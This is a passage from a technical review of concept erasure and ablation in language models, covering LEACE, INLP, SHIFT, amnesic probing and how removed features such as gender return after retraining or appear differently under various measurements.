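Belrose and colleagues used BERT without training it on the biographies. They took one vector per biography from the last layer, fitted a logistic regression to predict the 28 professions, and applied LEACE to the vectors. They then refitted the logistic regression on the erased vectors.

| Vectors | Readout | Accuracy for profession | TPR gap |
|---|---|---|---|
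| Original | Original | 79.3% | 0.198 |
| Erased | Original, frozen | 77.3% | 0.084 |
| Erased | Refitted | 78.1% | 0.158 |

With the frozen readout, erasure reduced the gap by 0.114, or 58 percent. Refitting then restored

(0.158 − 0.084) / (0.198 − 0.084) = 0.074 / 0.114

or 65 percent of what erasure had removed. The net reduction is 0.040, which is 20 percent of the original gap. In exchange, accuracy rose by 0.8 points.

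The net fraction removed, 20 percent, depends on what gap complete removal would leave. If that gap were 0.05, the fraction would be 0.040 / 0.148, or 27 percent. The 65 percent would not change, because that gap cancels out of both differences.

These calculations assume that the 0.084 gap comes from the original, frozen readout. The paper is ambiguous, because it first describes a classifier fitted on the erased vectors and later reports a higher gap after "re-fitting". But fitting the same logistic regression twice to the same vectors should give the same gap, so the 0.084 almost certainly comes from the original readout. The correlation between the gaps and the share of women in each profession fell from 0.867 to 0.392 before refitting.

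Holstege and colleagues ran a similar comparison with three erasers that all remove the same direction. SAL is equivalent to mean projection here because gender has two values. SPLICE is another name for SPLINCE. The gaps are in percentage points.

| Eraser | Gap, frozen readout | Gap, refitted readout |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.20 | 14.24 |
| SAL | 13.26 | 12.90 |
| LEACE | 12.12 | 13.13 |
| SPLICE | 12.36 | 13.27 |

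LEACE removed 15 percent of the gap with the frozen readout and 8 percent with the refitted one, so refitting undid about half of its effect. In the first row, which serves as a control, refitting alone didn't widen the gap.

With SAL, however, refitting made the gap slightly smaller. This fits Holstege and colleagues' theorem that a linear readout refitted without regularisation makes the same predictions after any of these erasers. Refitting therefore moves the gap towards the same value for every eraser, whether the frozen gap was larger or smaller. Holstege and colleagues did use regularisation here, but the refitted results were still statistically indistinguishable. The refitted gap depends on the direction removed and the training data, while the frozen gap also depends on how well the old weights suit the edited vectors.

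Both reductions are much smaller than in *LEACE*, possibly because Holstege and colleagues generally trained BERT itself to predict professions before erasing gender. RLACE also had little effect on a BERT model trained this way.

*Explaining Text Classifiers with Counterfactual Representations* (2024) instead added artificial representations with the other gender to the training data. It reports that the average gap, weighted by the size of each profession, fell from 0.070 to 0.060, or about 14 percent, again with a newly trained classifier. It describes the results of training on LEACE-erased vectors as comparable.

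### How a linear readout regains the gap

A linear readout can regain a gender gap from vectors that linearly guard gender. The guarantee concerns the average score over all women and all men, while the TPR gap depends on which score is highest for the men and women in one profession.

Suppose there are four equally common professions, nurse and surgeon in medicine and teacher and professor in education. Women make up 80 percent of the nurses and teachers, but only 20 percent of the surgeons and professors. Each person's vector contains three numbers:

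- Field is +1 for medicine and −1 for education.
- Gender is +1 for women and −1 for men.
- Style is the product of the other two, so it is +1 for women in medicine and men in education, and −1 for everyone else.

Suppose the original readout uses field and gender. It labels all women in medicine as nurses and all men in medicine as surgeons, and it separates teachers from professors by gender in the same way. It is right 80 percent of the time, and it correctly labels every female nurse and no male nurses.

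LEACE sets the gender number to zero for everyone. It leaves field and style unchanged, because each averages zero for both women and men. The frozen readout can still identify the field but can't distinguish between its two professions, so accuracy drops to 50 percent and the gap disappears.

A refitted readout can use these scores:

nurse = 2 × field + style
surgeon = 2 × field − style
teacher = −2 × field − style
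professor = −2 × field + style

A woman in medicine gets scores of 3 for "nurse", 1 for "surgeon", −3 for "teacher" and −1 for "professor". A man in medicine gets 1, 3, −1 and −3, in the same order. The readout again labels every woman in medicine as a nurse and every man as a surgeon, so accuracy returns to 80 percent and the whole gap returns. The linear guarantee still holds. For example, the "nurse" score averages zero among women, who get 3 in medicine and −3 in education, and also among men, who get 1 and −1.

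In this example, the readout uses a difference in averages within each field and profession. Choosing the highest score can create a gap even without such a difference. Suppose the "nurse" score exceeds the highest other score by 1 on average for both female and male nurses. If this margin is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 for women and 2 for men, the readout correctly labels 84 percent of the female nurses but only 69 percent of the male ones.

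Belrose and colleagues proved that every linear score has the same average for men and women on erased vectors, which they call statistical parity. The theorem doesn't cover the choice of the highest score, and the two examples prove that a gap can return there. If there are only two professions and they are correlated with gender, some conditional leakage is unavoidable as long as the vectors keep a linear signal about profession.

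These explanations for the 0.074 that BERT's readout regained are inferences, though, because Belrose and colleagues did not break the increase down by cause. The best support comes from Haghighatkhah and colleagues, who made the averages for men and women equal within each of the 28 professions. In their version of the biography experiment, this reduced BERT's gap by a little under half, compared with 20 percent for LEACE with a refitted readout. Differences in averages within professions therefore probably account for much of the regained gap. The comparison is imperfect because Haghighatkhah and colleagues removed up to 28 dimensions, while LEACE removed one.

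### Why retraining helped SHIFT

In SHIFT, by contrast, retraining made the classifier more accurate and slightly less dependent on gender. Marks and colleagues retrained only the linear readout, not the language model, as in the LEACE experiment, so the amount of retraining doesn't explain the difference.

The measures differ, but one can convert between them. If "agreement" is the share of answers that match gender on SHIFT's balanced test set, then

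average TPR gap in the stereotypical direction = 2 × agreement − 1

By this formula, the average gap was about 75 points originally, 8 after ablation and 4 after retraining. Retraining did not widen the gap on this measure either, so the choice of measure cannot explain why the two experiments disagree.

The training data look like a better explanation. A readout gains from using gender only where the other evidence leaves some doubt about the profession. Professors and nurses write very different biographies, and a readout trained on balanced data is right 93 percent of the time. With 28 professions, the readout is wrong about a fifth of the time, and gender can help it choose between similar ones, such as physician and surgeon. Choosing the highest of two scores also gives a readout much less opportunity to leak gender than choosing the highest of 28. These differences could explain why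 SHIFT did better even though gender predicted every label in its training set, a stronger correlation than the one across all 28 professions.

The edits also differ. SHIFT ablated 55 learned features, starting just after the embedding table, so later layers had less gender information to work with. This can remove differences within professions and nonlinear traces of gender, as well as overall differences in averages. LEACE removed a single direction from the final vector, after the network had computed it.

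One could separate the effect of the data from that of the edit by running LEACE on the two-profession task and SHIFT on all 28 professions. LEACE would have to be fitted on data other than SHIFT's training set, where the gender and profession labels are identical, so erasing gender would also erase all linear information about profession.

Later work partly confirms the SHIFT result. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) selected the gender features differently and trained a new linear classifier after ablating them. Agreement with gender stayed near 50 percent. But Muhamed and colleagues report one comparison in which a retrained classifier still agreed with gender 68.8 percent of the time with general-purpose autoencoders, compared with 52.1 percent with specialised ones. How safe it is to retrain may therefore depend on how completely the learned features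 captured gender.

### Hidden or deleted

If a small change to the weights brings a feature back, the edit probably hid it instead of deleting it. *Hidden not Deleted* studied this in a network small enough to trace every contribution. Its encoder compresses 16 numbers into 4, and its decoder reconstructs them. Each input number represents a feature that is present 10 percent of the time. Two of the features, A and B, point in opposite directions in the compressed vector.

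The experiment trained the decoder to stop reporting B while the encoder stayed fixed. Each output has the form

output = max(0, score + bias)

A very negative bias can keep a useful score from affecting the output. Suppose B raises the score from 0 to 0.3. With a bias of −0.5, the output is zero whether or not B is present, but with a bias of 0, the output is 0.3 when B is present and zero otherwise.

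In the trained networks, the output detected B with an AUC of 0.505 after suppression, about the same as guessing. Restoring B's bias to its earlier value, without changing any other number, raised the AUC to 0.815 on average across 100 networks. The recovery was only partial, since at a threshold with about 1 percent false alarms, the output detected 35.5 percent of the cases where B was present.

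A larger output is not enough to show that the feature has returned. Another patch replaced the clipped output with the absolute value of the score plus bias. B's output grew, but its AUC fell to 0.159 because the patch responded more strongly to A than to B.

Restoring the bias stopped working when the encoder was also free to change during suppression. The paper compared 30 pairs of networks, in which the encoder either stayed fixed or learned at the same rate as the decoder:

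| Encoder during suppression | AUC after restoring the bias | Linear probe of the compressed vector | Tree-based probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 0.820 | 0.867 | 0.931 |
| Trained | 0.501 | 0.511 | 0.722 |

With a trained encoder, B's contribution to the compressed vector shrank to about 1 percent of its original size. A linear probe could barely detect B, but a more flexible probe, built from decision trees, still detected it with an AUC of 0.722. The remaining information was weak and fragile, since adding a little noise to the vectors reduced the AUC to 0.502.

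A silent output therefore has at least three possible explanations. The feature may be intact behind a threshold, faint but still detectable, or gone. Restoring the bias identifies only the first. The test is also specific to this architecture, because restoring the bias raised the AUC only to 0.538 in a network with an extra layer. In a network with a smoother output function, the output shrank almost to zero but still detected B as well as before.

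B faded mainly because of training on the other outputs. Training only the other 15 outputs shrank B's contribution by 99 percent, but the contribution didn't shrink at all when B was always absent from the inputs. B was independent of the other features, so its presence in the shared vector only added noise to their reconstructions. Under simplifying assumptions, the added error is proportional to the square of B's contribution, so gradient descent reduces that contribution.

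Further training may delete an irrelevant feature but restore a spurious one, because a spurious feature correlates with the task. In *Bias in Bios*, for example, gender helps to predict profession, so training on professions can reinforce a gender signal rather than remove it as noise.

### When training turns to another cue

Retraining can also bring back an error without bringing back the removed feature, if the model uses a different cue. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (2022), Zhiheng Li and colleagues reported that reducing an image classifier's reliance on one shortcut can increase its reliance on others. They introduced UrbanCars, a set of images with controlled spurious cues, including the background and an object near the car. Most earlier methods assumed that the training data contain only one shortcut.

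Later work treats this as an open problem. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, points out that standard evaluations check only whether a model avoids known shortcuts, so they can miss a shift to an unknown one. *MiMu* (2025), which proposes a way to reduce several shortcuts at once, says the effects of their interactions are still unknown.

Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, gives a mathematical account of when this should happen. In a simple model, the features are independent of each other given the label. One is the core feature, which the classifier is supposed to use, and the rest are shortcuts. If a feature agrees with the label with probability ρ in the training data, a logistic regression gives it a strength of

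s = log(ρ / (1 − ρ))

The classifier adds the strengths of the features that point to the right label and subtracts the strengths of those that point to the wrong one. It is correct if the total is positive. Randomising a shortcut in the training data reduces its strength to zero.

Suppose the shape of a car agrees with the label 90 percent of the time, and the background and the nearby object each agree 95 percent of the time. Their strengths are 2.20, 2.94 and 2.94. The table shows the total for images in which the shape points to the right label.

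| Background | Object | Total before | Total after randomising the background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 8.09 | 5.14 |
| Wrong | Right | 2.20 | 5.14 |
| Right | Wrong | 2.20 | −0.75 |
| Wrong | Wrong | −3.69 | −0.75 |

Images with a misleading object but a helpful background were classified correctly before the intervention and incorrectly afterwards, because they lost the accidental support of the background. The strength of the object is 2.94 in both columns, so the classifier does not rely on it more than before. The lowest total rose from −3.69 to −0.75, and Alavi proves that covering more shortcuts can never reduce accuracy in the worst group in this model.

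In simulations, the theory correctly predicted whether a group's accuracy would rise or fall in 99.4 percent of 19,200 cases. Deep networks on synthetic and real images also showed the predicted pattern. When Alavi edited only half of the training examples, the effect was weaker and only 35 percent of the predicted losses occurred, because the classifiers kept some weight on the randomised shortcuts.

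Worse accuracy on one group is therefore poor evidence that a classifier has shifted to another cue, which would require a larger weight on that cue. The weight can grow when cues are correlated even among examples with the same label, which Alavi's model rules out. If "husband" is a noisy copy of the information in "she", a classifier gains little from it while "she" is available, but much more once "she" is removed. When De-Arteaga and colleagues deleted names and pronouns, their recurrent network put more weight on the word "women".

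### Relearning by fine-tuning

Fine-tuning a whole language model gives a removed feature more ways to return than refitting a readout. Studies of knowledge removal in 2025 and 2026 generally find that a little fine-tuning data is enough to bring the knowledge back. Suslik and colleagues fine-tuned edited models on a few paragraphs about the deleted topic. When earlier methods had been used for the deletion, Llama's accuracy on questions about the topic rose to between 70 and 76 percent, not far below its level before deletion. After their most thorough combination of edits, which changed both the token embeddings and later layers, accuracy reached only 35 percent.

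The paragraphs teach the model something about the topic, so some recovery is expected even after complete deletion. But the training procedure was the same for all methods, so new learning alone would presumably have helped them all by a similar amount. The large difference suggests that the earlier methods left traces that fine-tuning could use. Alternatively, the thorough edit may have damaged the model's ability to learn about the topic, since it often subtracts more than the deleted concept's estimated contribution.

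These results are about facts. A spurious feature may return even more easily, because ordinary training data for the task already contain the spurious correlation, whereas restoring a deleted fact requires supplying relevant text.

### Finding the source of the return

A removed feature can return because training finds surviving traces of it, because training shifts to a proxy, or because the network learns the feature again from data that still contain the correlation. These explanations lead to different experiments:

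| Source of the return | Experiment | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Surviving traces | Keep the encoder fixed, erase the feature more thoroughly, and refit the readout on the same data | Refitting restores less of the effect |
| A proxy | Change the proxy in test inputs while holding the removed feature constant, before and after refitting | The answers depend more on the proxy after refitting |
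| Fresh learning | Give the same further training to the edited network and to a similar one that never learned the feature | Both networks acquire the feature at about the same rate |

More thorough erasure can also remove information about the task, so researchers should compare it with an edit that does similar damage without targeting the feature. The proxy experiment works best with images or synthetic text, where researchers can change one cue at a time. In a biography, the word "husband" is a proxy if the edit was supposed to remove the pronoun "she", but a direct trace of the feature if the edit was supposed to remove gender.

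In the third experiment, if the edited network recovers the feature faster than the comparison network, that would suggest traces of the feature survived the edit. The comparison network has to be equally good at the task, which may be hard to arrange. One option is to train it on biographies of only one gender, as Kumar and colleagues did for their clean classifiers.

It would also be useful to repeat the retraining on data with equal numbers of men and women in every profession. Gender would then no longer help predict profession on average, so there would be much less reason for training to restore it. If the gap still returned, the cause would more likely be a real difference between men's and women's biographies, or unequal quality in the representations.

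In the LEACE experiment, BERT's weights stayed fixed, so the encoder cannot have relearned gender. The refitted readout must have used traces of gender, or proxies for it, that were already in the erased vectors. Refitting the readout on a balanced sample would show how much of the increase from 0.084 to 0.158 depends on the correlation in the training data.

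## How measurement changes the size of the remainder

BERT's TPR gap on the same erased vectors was 0.084 with a frozen readout and 0.158 with a refitted one. The choice of measure can matter just as much and can reverse the ranking of two removal methods.

### When a probe and a gap disagree

*Diverse Adversaries for Mitigating Bias in Training* (Han, Baldwin and Cohn, 2021) compared INLP with adversarial training on happy and sad tweets, again with dialect as the unwanted feature. Dialect matched the sentiment label in 80 percent of the training tweets, while the test data were balanced. One adversarial method trained the encoder against an ensemble of three dialect classifiers. A variant also penalised the classifiers for relying on the same information as each other.

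The true negative rate (TNR) gap in the table is the counterpart of the TPR gap for the negative class. Both gaps are in percentage points.

| Method | Dialect recovered from hidden layer | Dialect recovered from output scores | TPR gap | TNR gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 85.6% | 70.1% | 31.8 | 48.4 |
| INLP | 66.6% | 66.2% | 25.1 | 40.7 |
| Adversarial ensemble | 85.3% | 63.2% | 12.0 | 31.8 |
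| Diverse ensemble | 84.5% | 61.1% | 8.4 | 24.7 |

If complete removal means that dialect can be recovered from the hidden layer with only 50 percent accuracy and the TPR gap is zero, INLP removed 53 percent of the dialect signal but only 21 percent of the gap. The ordinary ensemble removed 1 percent of the signal and 62 percent of the gap.

A two-class readout uses only one direction of a 300-dimensional hidden layer. Adversarial training adjusts the encoder and the readout together, so dialect can stay in directions that the readout ignores. After INLP, a readout refitted on skewed data can still use whatever dialect information is left. A probe of the hidden layer is the right test for whether someone could extract the dialect, and the gap is the right test for unequal treatment.

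The TPR gap can also mislead when considered alone. Han and colleagues included a baseline that sorted an existing model's emoji predictions into happy and sad. Its TPR gap was 0.5 points, but its TNR gap was 18 points. A classifier that labels nearly everything positive has a high true positive rate for both groups, so any difference between them appears only in the true negative rate.

### Errors that hide a remainder

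The easiest mistake is to test an eraser on the data used to fit it. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* points out that after LEACE, a fully trained logistic regression has an AUC of exactly 0.5 on those data by construction, regardless of its AUC on new data.

A calculation shows how much this can hide. Suppose a representation has 768 independent numbers, each with variance 1 within each gender, and the averages for men and women are a distance of 2 apart. A researcher estimates the difference from 5,000 men and 5,000 women and projects it out:

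1. The average of 5,000 values has variance 1/5,000, so each number in the estimated difference has an error with variance 2/5,000, or 0.0004.
2. Over all 768 numbers, the error has a length of about √(768 × 0.0004), or 0.55.
3. Almost all of this error is at right angles to the true difference. The estimated direction is therefore off by an angle whose tangent is 0.55/2, which is about 15.5 degrees.
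4. Projecting out the estimated direction leaves sin(15.5°), or 27 percent, of the true difference.

In general, with n balanced examples, d dimensions and a true difference of length δ, the share that survives is about

1 / √(1 + nδ² / (4(d − 1)))

| Examples used for fitting | Share of the true difference that survives |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 66% |
| 10,000 | 27% |
| 100,000 | 9% |
| 1,000,000 | 3% |

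With 10,000 examples, erasure would reduce the best possible linear classifier's accuracy from 84 percent to about 61 percent, which is still above the 50 percent expected by chance. A probe on the data used to fit the eraser would detect none of this remaining signal, and a probe on new data could miss most of it. For example, a simple classifier based on the difference in averages and trained on 2,000 new examples would be only about 54 percent accurate, because it has the same estimation problem as the eraser. These figures are only a guide, because real representations don't consist of independent numbers with equal variance.

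### Wrong labels

Errors in the gender labels also affect the edit, but random ones do surprisingly little harm. LEACE uses the labels only through the direction of their covariance with the representation. Let Z be 1 for women and 0 for men, and suppose each label is wrong with probability ε, regardless of anything else about the person. The average recorded label is then ε for men and 1 − ε for women, so

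Cov(X, recorded label) = (1 − 2ε) × Cov(X, Z)

Label errors shrink the covariance but don't change its direction, so LEACE removes the same direction as before. This also holds if the error rates for men and women differ, as long as they add up to less than 1. The only drawback is more sampling error. With 10 percent of the labels wrong, the apparent difference in the example falls from 2 to 1.6, and the share that survives rises from 27 to 33 percent.

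Systematic errors are worse because more data doesn't fix them. Suppose the first number in a representation is 1 for nurses and 0 for surgeons, the second is 1 for women and 0 for men, and the four groups are equally large. The true gender difference is (0, 1). If the records list 20 percent of the female surgeons as men, the recorded women include a larger share of nurses than the recorded men do, and the difference between the recorded groups is about (0.10, 0.91). Projecting out this recorded difference leaves 11 percent of the true gender difference. A probe trained on the same records would make the erasure look perfect, because the recorded groups now have equal averages.

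Such errors are likely when a program assigns the labels. For concept scrubbing, *LEACE* used part-of-speech labels from an automatic tagger, which presumably makes more mistakes on some words than on others.

### Errors that exaggerate a remainder

A remainder looks too large if the researcher sets the floor too low, and this applies to probes as well as to the TPR gap. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* derives a better comparison for probes than chance. Someone who knows only the task label can predict the feature with an AUC of

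1/2 + |β|/2

where β is again the difference in the label's rate between the two groups. For the chest X-rays, β was 0.77, so the diagnosis alone predicts the chest tube with an AUC of 0.885. After LEACE, a classifier without the diagnosis detected the tube with an AUC of 0.804. That is far above 0.5, but below what the diagnosis alone would allow.

The AUC among images with the same diagnosis was still 0.771, so the representation contained information about the tube beyond the diagnosis. A score above the label-only figure proves that the representation contains such extra information, but a score below it doesn't rule this out.

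General damage is harder to deal with because it shifts different measures in opposite directions. Suppose a classifier has 24 percent accuracy on its worst group, and a classifier trained on balanced data has 92 percent. An edit removes the spurious feature completely but also damages the representation, so accuracy rises only to 82 percent. The measured fraction removed is then 58/68, or 85 percent, and the other 15 percent looks like remaining reliance on the feature. Something similar probably happened in SHIFT, where retraining made up most of the shortfall.

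Damage has the opposite effect on the TPR gap. If an edit replaces a share q of a two-class model's answers with coin flips, it multiplies both the gap and the model's margin over chance by 1 − q. In Akbari and colleagues' experiment with the most strongly skewed tweets, nonlinear erasure lowered accuracy from 72.4 to 57.8 percent, leaving 35 percent of the original margin over chance. Coin flips that lowered accuracy this much would have reduced the gap from 0.382 to 0.133, and the measured gap was 0.092. Lost accuracy could therefore account for most of the reduction, although real damage need not resemble coin flips. With uncorrelated tweets, accuracy hardly changed. Coin flips would have reduced the gap only from 0.136 to 0.131, but the measured gap was 0.091.

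### Amnesic probing

In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues used INLP to test whether BERT relies on various linguistic properties to predict words. They removed one property at a time, kept BERT's weights frozen and measured the loss of accuracy.

The method has two controls. The first removes the same number of random directions, to show how much damage comes from losing dimensions. The second adds the correct labels for the property back to the edited vectors and trains the output layer to use them. If accuracy recovers, losing the property is enough to explain the damage.

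The table shows results for BERT's last layer, in a version of the task where BERT could see the word it had to predict. BERT's accuracy before any edit was about 94 percent.

| Property removed | Directions removed | Probe accuracy before | Word accuracy after INLP | After random removal | After INLP, labels added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% | 73.8% |
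| Fine part of speech | 585 | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% | 92.7% |
| Coarse part of speech | 264 | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% | 97.3% |
| Type of named entity | 133 | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% | 96.1% |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% | 97.0% |

A probe was 85 percent accurate at detecting whether a word started a phrase, compared with 59 percent for always guessing the more common answer. Yet removing this information slightly improved BERT's predictions. Across the six properties that Elazar and colleagues tested, probe accuracy did not correlate with how much removal harmed predictions, although six properties are too few to rule out a correlation.

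Removing grammatical relations with INLP lowered accuracy by 87 points, but the random control lowered it by 82, so at most a small part of the loss is specific to the property. The labels control is less strict than it looks, because training with the correct labels raised accuracy by three or four points even when nothing had been removed. Elazar and colleagues acknowledge that such training can compensate for the loss of unrelated information.

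Kumar and colleagues had already shown with clean classifiers that INLP can lower accuracy without removing anything the model uses. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues repeated the amnesic probing experiment with LEACE to measure how much this matters. Each random control removed as many directions as the method it was compared with.

| Property removed | INLP | Random control | LEACE | Random control |
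|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 8.7% | 4.7% | 86.8% | 93.7% |
| Fine part of speech | 14.6% | 4.9% | 71.0% | 94.0% |
| Coarse part of speech | 73.0% | 90.2% | 90.2% | 94.0% |

Removing grammatical relations caused a loss of 85 points with INLP but 7 with LEACE. They looked like the most important of the three properties with INLP, but fine part of speech was well ahead with LEACE. Grammatical relations still matter, because LEACE did more harm than its random control in every row.

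INLP failed to beat its random control in the first two rows, but this doesn't show that BERT ignores the properties. A random control is useful only when it leaves the model mostly intact, and the control for grammatical relations removed 779 random directions from 768-dimensional vectors, which leaves nothing. INLP's directions presumably overlapped, so some information survived.

The pattern of errors is better evidence that BERT uses part of speech. When Dobrzeniecka and colleagues removed coarse part of speech, accuracy on determiners such as "the" fell by 79 points with INLP and 68 with LEACE. Accuracy on nouns fell by 16 points with INLP and rose by about one with LEACE. One would expect this difference if BERT uses part of speech, because knowing that the word is a determiner leaves only a few candidates, while knowing that it is a noun leaves thousands. Judging by the percentages,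 the sample probably included only a few dozen determiners, but Elazar and colleagues had found the same contrast in a larger sample.

Erasing the same number of random directions is not always an adequate control, because a random direction may carry much less variation than the one being tested. *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning* (Billa, 2026) matched the size of the change instead. Erasing negation from BERT's layer 11 reduced the distance between minimally different sentences by 9.9 percent, compared with 0.1 percent for the matched random edit. This measures a change in the representation rather than in the model's answers. Three of the eleven checks of whether the edits affected only the intended concept failed, one because the test was too easy to reveal any loss.

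### Completeness and selectivity

*How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies and colleagues, 2024) scored edits on how fully they change the target property (completeness) and how little they change others (selectivity). BERT had to choose the verb in sentences such as "the boy with the keys … the door". The target property was the grammatical number of "boy" (singular or plural), and the other property was the grammatical number of "keys".

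After the edit, separate probes trained on unedited vectors measure both properties. If a probe gives "singular" a probability of p, the completeness of a removal is 1 − 2|p − ½|, which is 1 when p is ½ and 0 when p is 0 or 1. Some edits swap the property instead of removing it, and their completeness is the probability that the probe gives to the new value.

| Method | Edit | Completeness | Selectivity |
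|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | Linear removal | 0.33 | 0.78 |
| RLACE | Linear removal | 0.30 | 0.78 |
| AlterRep | Linear swap | 1.00 | 0.72 |
| FGSM | Nonlinear swap | 0.89 | 0.40 |

INLP moves each vector onto the boundaries of its classifiers, and AlterRep uses the same classifiers to push each vector to the other side. Canby and colleagues conclude that removing a feature is far less reliable than swapping its value.

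However, a completeness of 0.33 does not mean that 67 percent of the information remains, because the frozen probe may give confident answers about edited vectors that no longer contain the property. If it gave "singular" a probability of 0.835 for every sentence, completeness would be 0.33 even though its answers contained no information about the subject's number. Canby and colleagues suggest a related explanation. The subject of an English sentence is always singular or plural, so the probe was never trained on a vector without the property. The frozen probe shows how an existing reader of the vectors responds to the edit, so finding out whether information remains would require a newly trained probe.

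In *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs*, Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2026) edit the representation without using a probe. They move it in whatever direction most increases, for example, the model's preference for "are" over "is". This scored higher on both measures combined than earlier methods in Llama-3-8B and Pythia-70M. It is a good way to change the output but a poor test of whether the model uses a property, because the edit is chosen for its effect on the output. At the last layer, the direction is the difference between the output weights for the two words.

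### What to put in place of the ablated activity

Swapping can also have a larger effect than removal. BERT chose the right verb 98.6 percent of the time. Removing the subject's number should at worst reduce its accuracy to chance, a loss of about 49 points, while a perfect swap could make almost every answer wrong. The same issue arises when a researcher ablates a component and must choose a replacement value.

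Suppose a component has an activity of 3 for women and 1 for men, and adds this activity to the score for "nurse":

| Replacement | Women | Men | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Zero | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean of a balanced sample | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Mean of a sample with 80% women | 2.6 | 2.6 | 0 |
| Value from the other gender | 1 | 3 | −2 |

Setting the feature to any constant removes the difference between men and women. Setting it to zero also lowers the average score for "nurse" by 2, so the model misses more nurses of both genders. The balanced mean avoids this, but a mean from a skewed sample also shifts the scores. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) describes the difference between zero and mean ablation by splitting a component's activity into its average and its variation around that average. Zero ablation removes both, and mean ablation removes only the variation.

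The swap changes the difference by 4, twice as much as removal does. On Ahmad and colleagues' dose scale, mean ablation has a dose of zero only if the reference sample is balanced.

The choice between zero and mean ablation matters more when average activity is further from zero. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compared the losses from the two methods in seven language models. The correlation was at least 0.988 in five models, whose average activities were close to zero, but only 0.541 in GPT-2, whose averages often were not close to zero. Mean ablation of the selected units also lowered accuracy by 7.9 percent, compared with 5.8 percent for random units, so most of the loss was general damage.

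In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026), it hardly mattered whether the outputs of ablated attention heads were replaced with zeros or means. Ablating five heads lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score on a set of school mathematics problems by 40.6 percent with zeros and 36.3 percent with means, a difference within the spread between samples. Ablating five random heads lowered it by only 6 percent. The choice mattered more in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, which ranked GPT-2's heads by the effect of ablating each one alone. This ranking identified backup heads with an AUC of 0.60 using zeros and 0.75 using means.

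*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) proposes replacing a component's activity with the constant that gives the model the lowest loss. Zeros, means and random values from other inputs also remove the component's information about the current input, but they can never give a lower loss than this constant. Any extra loss they cause must therefore come from disrupting the rest of the model's computation, not from the missing information. So the optimal constant is a sensible choice for estimating how much a model depends on a spurious feature, provided the researcher picks it on data where the feature doesn't predict the label.

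A replacement can also create a representation that the model would never produce by itself. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) found that common interventions often do this. Some of these shifts are harmless, but others can change the answer through a route the model doesn't normally use. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) cites earlier work in which an edit succeeded by activating a dormant pathway, although researchers dispute how often this happens.

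### Dividing up a remainder

A series of measurements can narrow down the cause of a remainder, but no single measurement can identify it. All of them should use examples held out from fitting the eraser, and each edit should be compared with a random control of the same size.

| Measurement | If the effect is near the floor | If the effect is clearly above the floor |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle: a model trained without the correlation | This sets the floor, so it has no target of its own | The floor is above zero, and earlier estimates of the remainder were too high |
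| Edited model with a frozen readout | The original weights no longer use the feature | The old weights still use traces or copies that the edit missed |
| Edited model with a refitted readout | Training finds little to use | Training has found traces or proxies |
| Erasure within each task label, then refitting | Linear differences within labels caused the remainder | Nonlinear traces, proxies or sampling error are involved |
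| Erasure at every layer, with later weights frozen | Copies or recomputation caused the remainder | The cause is a nonlinear trace or general damage |
| Nonlinear probe among examples with the same label | There is probably little information left to use | Information remains, but the model may not use it |

The oracle should be about as accurate as the edited model, since a less accurate model can have a different gap for unrelated reasons. One can train it on equal numbers of men and women in every profession, or give more weight to the rarer gender in each profession. Repeating the training on several random samples shows how much of the gap is noise.

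Erasing a feature at every layer, rather than at just one, can make a large difference when several layers follow the edit. When Elazar and colleagues removed coarse part of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, probes of later layers lost only 6 to 13 points of accuracy, compared with 17 to 46 points when they removed it from a layer after the seventh.

If the nonlinear probe finds information, the researcher still has to find out whether the model uses it. This requires removing the information with a nonlinear eraser and measuring the gap again, first with the readout frozen and then with it refitted.

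Suppose these measurements on a profession classifier give the following gaps:

| Model | TPR gap |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.20 |
| Oracle | 0.05 |
| LEACE, frozen readout | 0.08 |
| LEACE, refitted readout | 0.15 |
| Erasure within professions, refitted readout | 0.10 |
| Nonlinear erasure within professions, refitted readout | 0.07 |

Complete removal would lower the gap by 0.15. With the frozen readout, LEACE achieves 80 percent of this reduction and leaves a remainder of 0.03 above the floor. Refitting the readout adds 0.07 to the remainder, bringing it to 0.10, so LEACE then achieves 33 percent of the reduction.

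The same 0.10 can also be split by kind of information. Linear differences within professions account for 0.05, nonlinear traces account for 0.03, and 0.02 is unexplained. Adding these figures to the previous ones would count the same effect twice, because the classifier uses the traces to regain the feature when it is refitted.

The shares also depend on the order of the edits, because two traces may carry the same information. Researchers can check this by running the edits in both orders. If nonlinear erasure lowers the gap by 0.03 when it comes last and by 0.06 when it comes first, its share is between those values, and the difference shows how much the two kinds of trace overlap.
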